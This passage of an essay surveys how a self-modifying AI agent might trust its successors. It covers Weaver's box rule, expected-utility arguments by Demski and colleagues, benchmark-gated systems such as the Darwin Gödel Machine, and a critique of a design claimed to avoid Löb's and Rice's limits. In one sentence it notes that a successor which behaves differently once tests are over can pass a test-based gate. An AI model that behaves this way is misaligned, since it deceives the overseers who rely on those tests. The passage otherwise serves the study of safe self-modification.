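Weaver then changes the rule for acting to the *box rule*, under which "A is assertible" (□A) permits any action that A permits. A machine that has proved "A, or else □A" can now act, because A is assertible in both cases. Weaver proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, no false statement of arithmetic is provably assertible, so the rule is safe for arithmetical statements. The theory's consistency alone does not guarantee this.

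In the register example, the parent could use the box rule to approve a successor that writes a pair only when it has a proof that the pair is safe. Approving a successor that itself follows the box rule is harder, because that successor may act on a proof that "b is safe" is assertible, or that "'b is safe' is assertible" is assertible, and the parent does not know how many layers of "is assertible" there will be.

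For this case, Weaver gives the parent a number κ₁, the successor a number κ₂, and so on, with axioms stating that each number is one greater than the next. Before acting, the successor must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over. The parent's reasoning about that proof adds one layer, giving the κ₁ layers that the parent's own rule requires. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing like this forever. But any finite number of the axioms can hold together, and a proof uses only finitely many, so the axioms do not introduce a contradiction.

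Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one. The solution also seems to allow the procrastination paradox. If every agent presses the button only when it lacks permission to activate another agent, each will have permission, and none will press it. The solution doesn't remove undecidability either. A machine can list everything the box rule permits, so if the rule permits only good programs, it excludes infinitely many good ones.

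### Expected utility in place of proof

A parent that acts on probabilities does not need to prove the soundness schema. Suppose the parent is 99 per cent sure that a successor will write 2 and 6, and thinks the successor will otherwise incur the penalty. Approving the successor is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.80 dollars on average, so the parent approves it. This gate is not reliable, and the parent still needs some reason to be 99 per cent sure.

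In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to change how it will act later. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have committed to before knowing what situation it would face. They give preliminary proofs that some agents of this kind never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

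The easiest result is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation at once. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. But the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to rely on a later one.

An agent that decides one step at a time may have good reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that must choose between a red and a green button twice, and whose memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent expects to choose red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now, but it would get more if it could force itself to choose green both times. The main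 theorem excludes such cases and makes several other assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | An action can fix only one other response, and cannot force further modifications |
| Fairness | Fixing that response is worth the same as acting outwardly the same way and giving that response anyway |
| Coordination | The other action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination |
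| Knowledge of the decision rule | The agent is certain that its other choice will be the action with the highest expected utility |
| Faith in the other choice | The agent expects whatever the rule picks to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now |

Suppose the agent considers forcing a particular later action. This is worth no more than forcing the best later action it can name now. By the last assumption, the action the decision rule will pick is worth at least as much, and the agent will take that action anyway. So it gains nothing by forcing a choice, even though it does not yet know what it will choose.

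Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. It plays the same role as the soundness schema did for the proof-based parent, since the agent has to start out confident in choices it has not yet made. The proof also requires the agent to have consistent expectations about its own expectations. They cite a framework by Christiano and others that allows this but is not feasible to compute. Logical induction also deals with this kind of self-reference, but they say it does not yet support a suitable version of their decision theory. The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change its own design, whereas a parent often wants to approve a successor with a different and better one.

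The theorem does not address undecidability either. It takes the expected utilities as given and excludes problems in which one modification leads to another forever. A real agent would have to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do, and no method that always halts can be right about every program.

### Testing changes on benchmarks

Engineers who build self-modifying systems generally use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, takes its name partly from Schmidhuber's design but does not require a proof that a change is an improvement. It rewrites the code that surrounds a language model, keeps an archive of different versions, and judges them on benchmarks. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this and similar systems and concludes that practical designs have replaced proof with statistical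 evidence.

A gate of this kind always reaches a verdict if every test has a time limit. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because the gate never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that the statement has a proof. But the gate is no longer reliable. In the ten-task example, every accepted change improved the test result, but the last program was half as good as the first. A successor that behaves differently once the tests are over can also pass.

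Two later systems are meant to improve on a simple test score. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the Huxley Gödel Machine rates a version by the estimated success of all its descendants, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators develop along with the agents. Looking at descendants may show whether a change will help or hinder later progress, but the system still has to measure them with limited tests. If the evaluators can change, something has to judge whether the new ones are better, which brings back the parent's original problem of judging its successor.

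### A claim to avoid both limits

Zhang and colleagues also propose their own design, which they say sidesteps Rice's theorem and does not depend on the kind of self-proof that Löb's theorem rules out. Their program reads its own source code, simulates itself for at most N steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. It needs only what the paper calls "approximate successor trust" over the N steps, not a proof that its successor reasons correctly.

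The claim about Rice's theorem is correct in the same limited sense as Theorem 3 of Moser and colleagues. The program can evaluate what happens within N steps, but Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that it remains undecidable whether an arbitrary successor meets the real objective. The simulation may also reveal very little. In the paper's definition, the simulated copy begins by simulating itself for N steps, which takes at least N steps, so the record ends before the copy has evaluated or changed anything.

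The claim about Löb's theorem has less support. The paper does not define approximate trust precisely or show when a successor deserves it. It does prove that, after certain rewrites, the successor will also read, simulate, evaluate and modify itself. This shows that the successor has the same kind of design, but not that its modifications will be good.

To get a stronger guarantee, Zhang and colleagues use an appendix to replace the evaluator with one that accepts a rewrite only with a proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem. They show that the resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. The limit of N steps now only divides the search for proofs into stages, each continuing from the last, and the proofs are about utility over the machine's whole life. This version therefore faces the Löbian obstacle that Fallenstein and Soares found in the Gödel machine, and rejects good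 rewrites that have no proof. Its optimality guarantee also depends on Schmidhuber's mistaken assumption that the axioms need only be consistent, when they have to be true.
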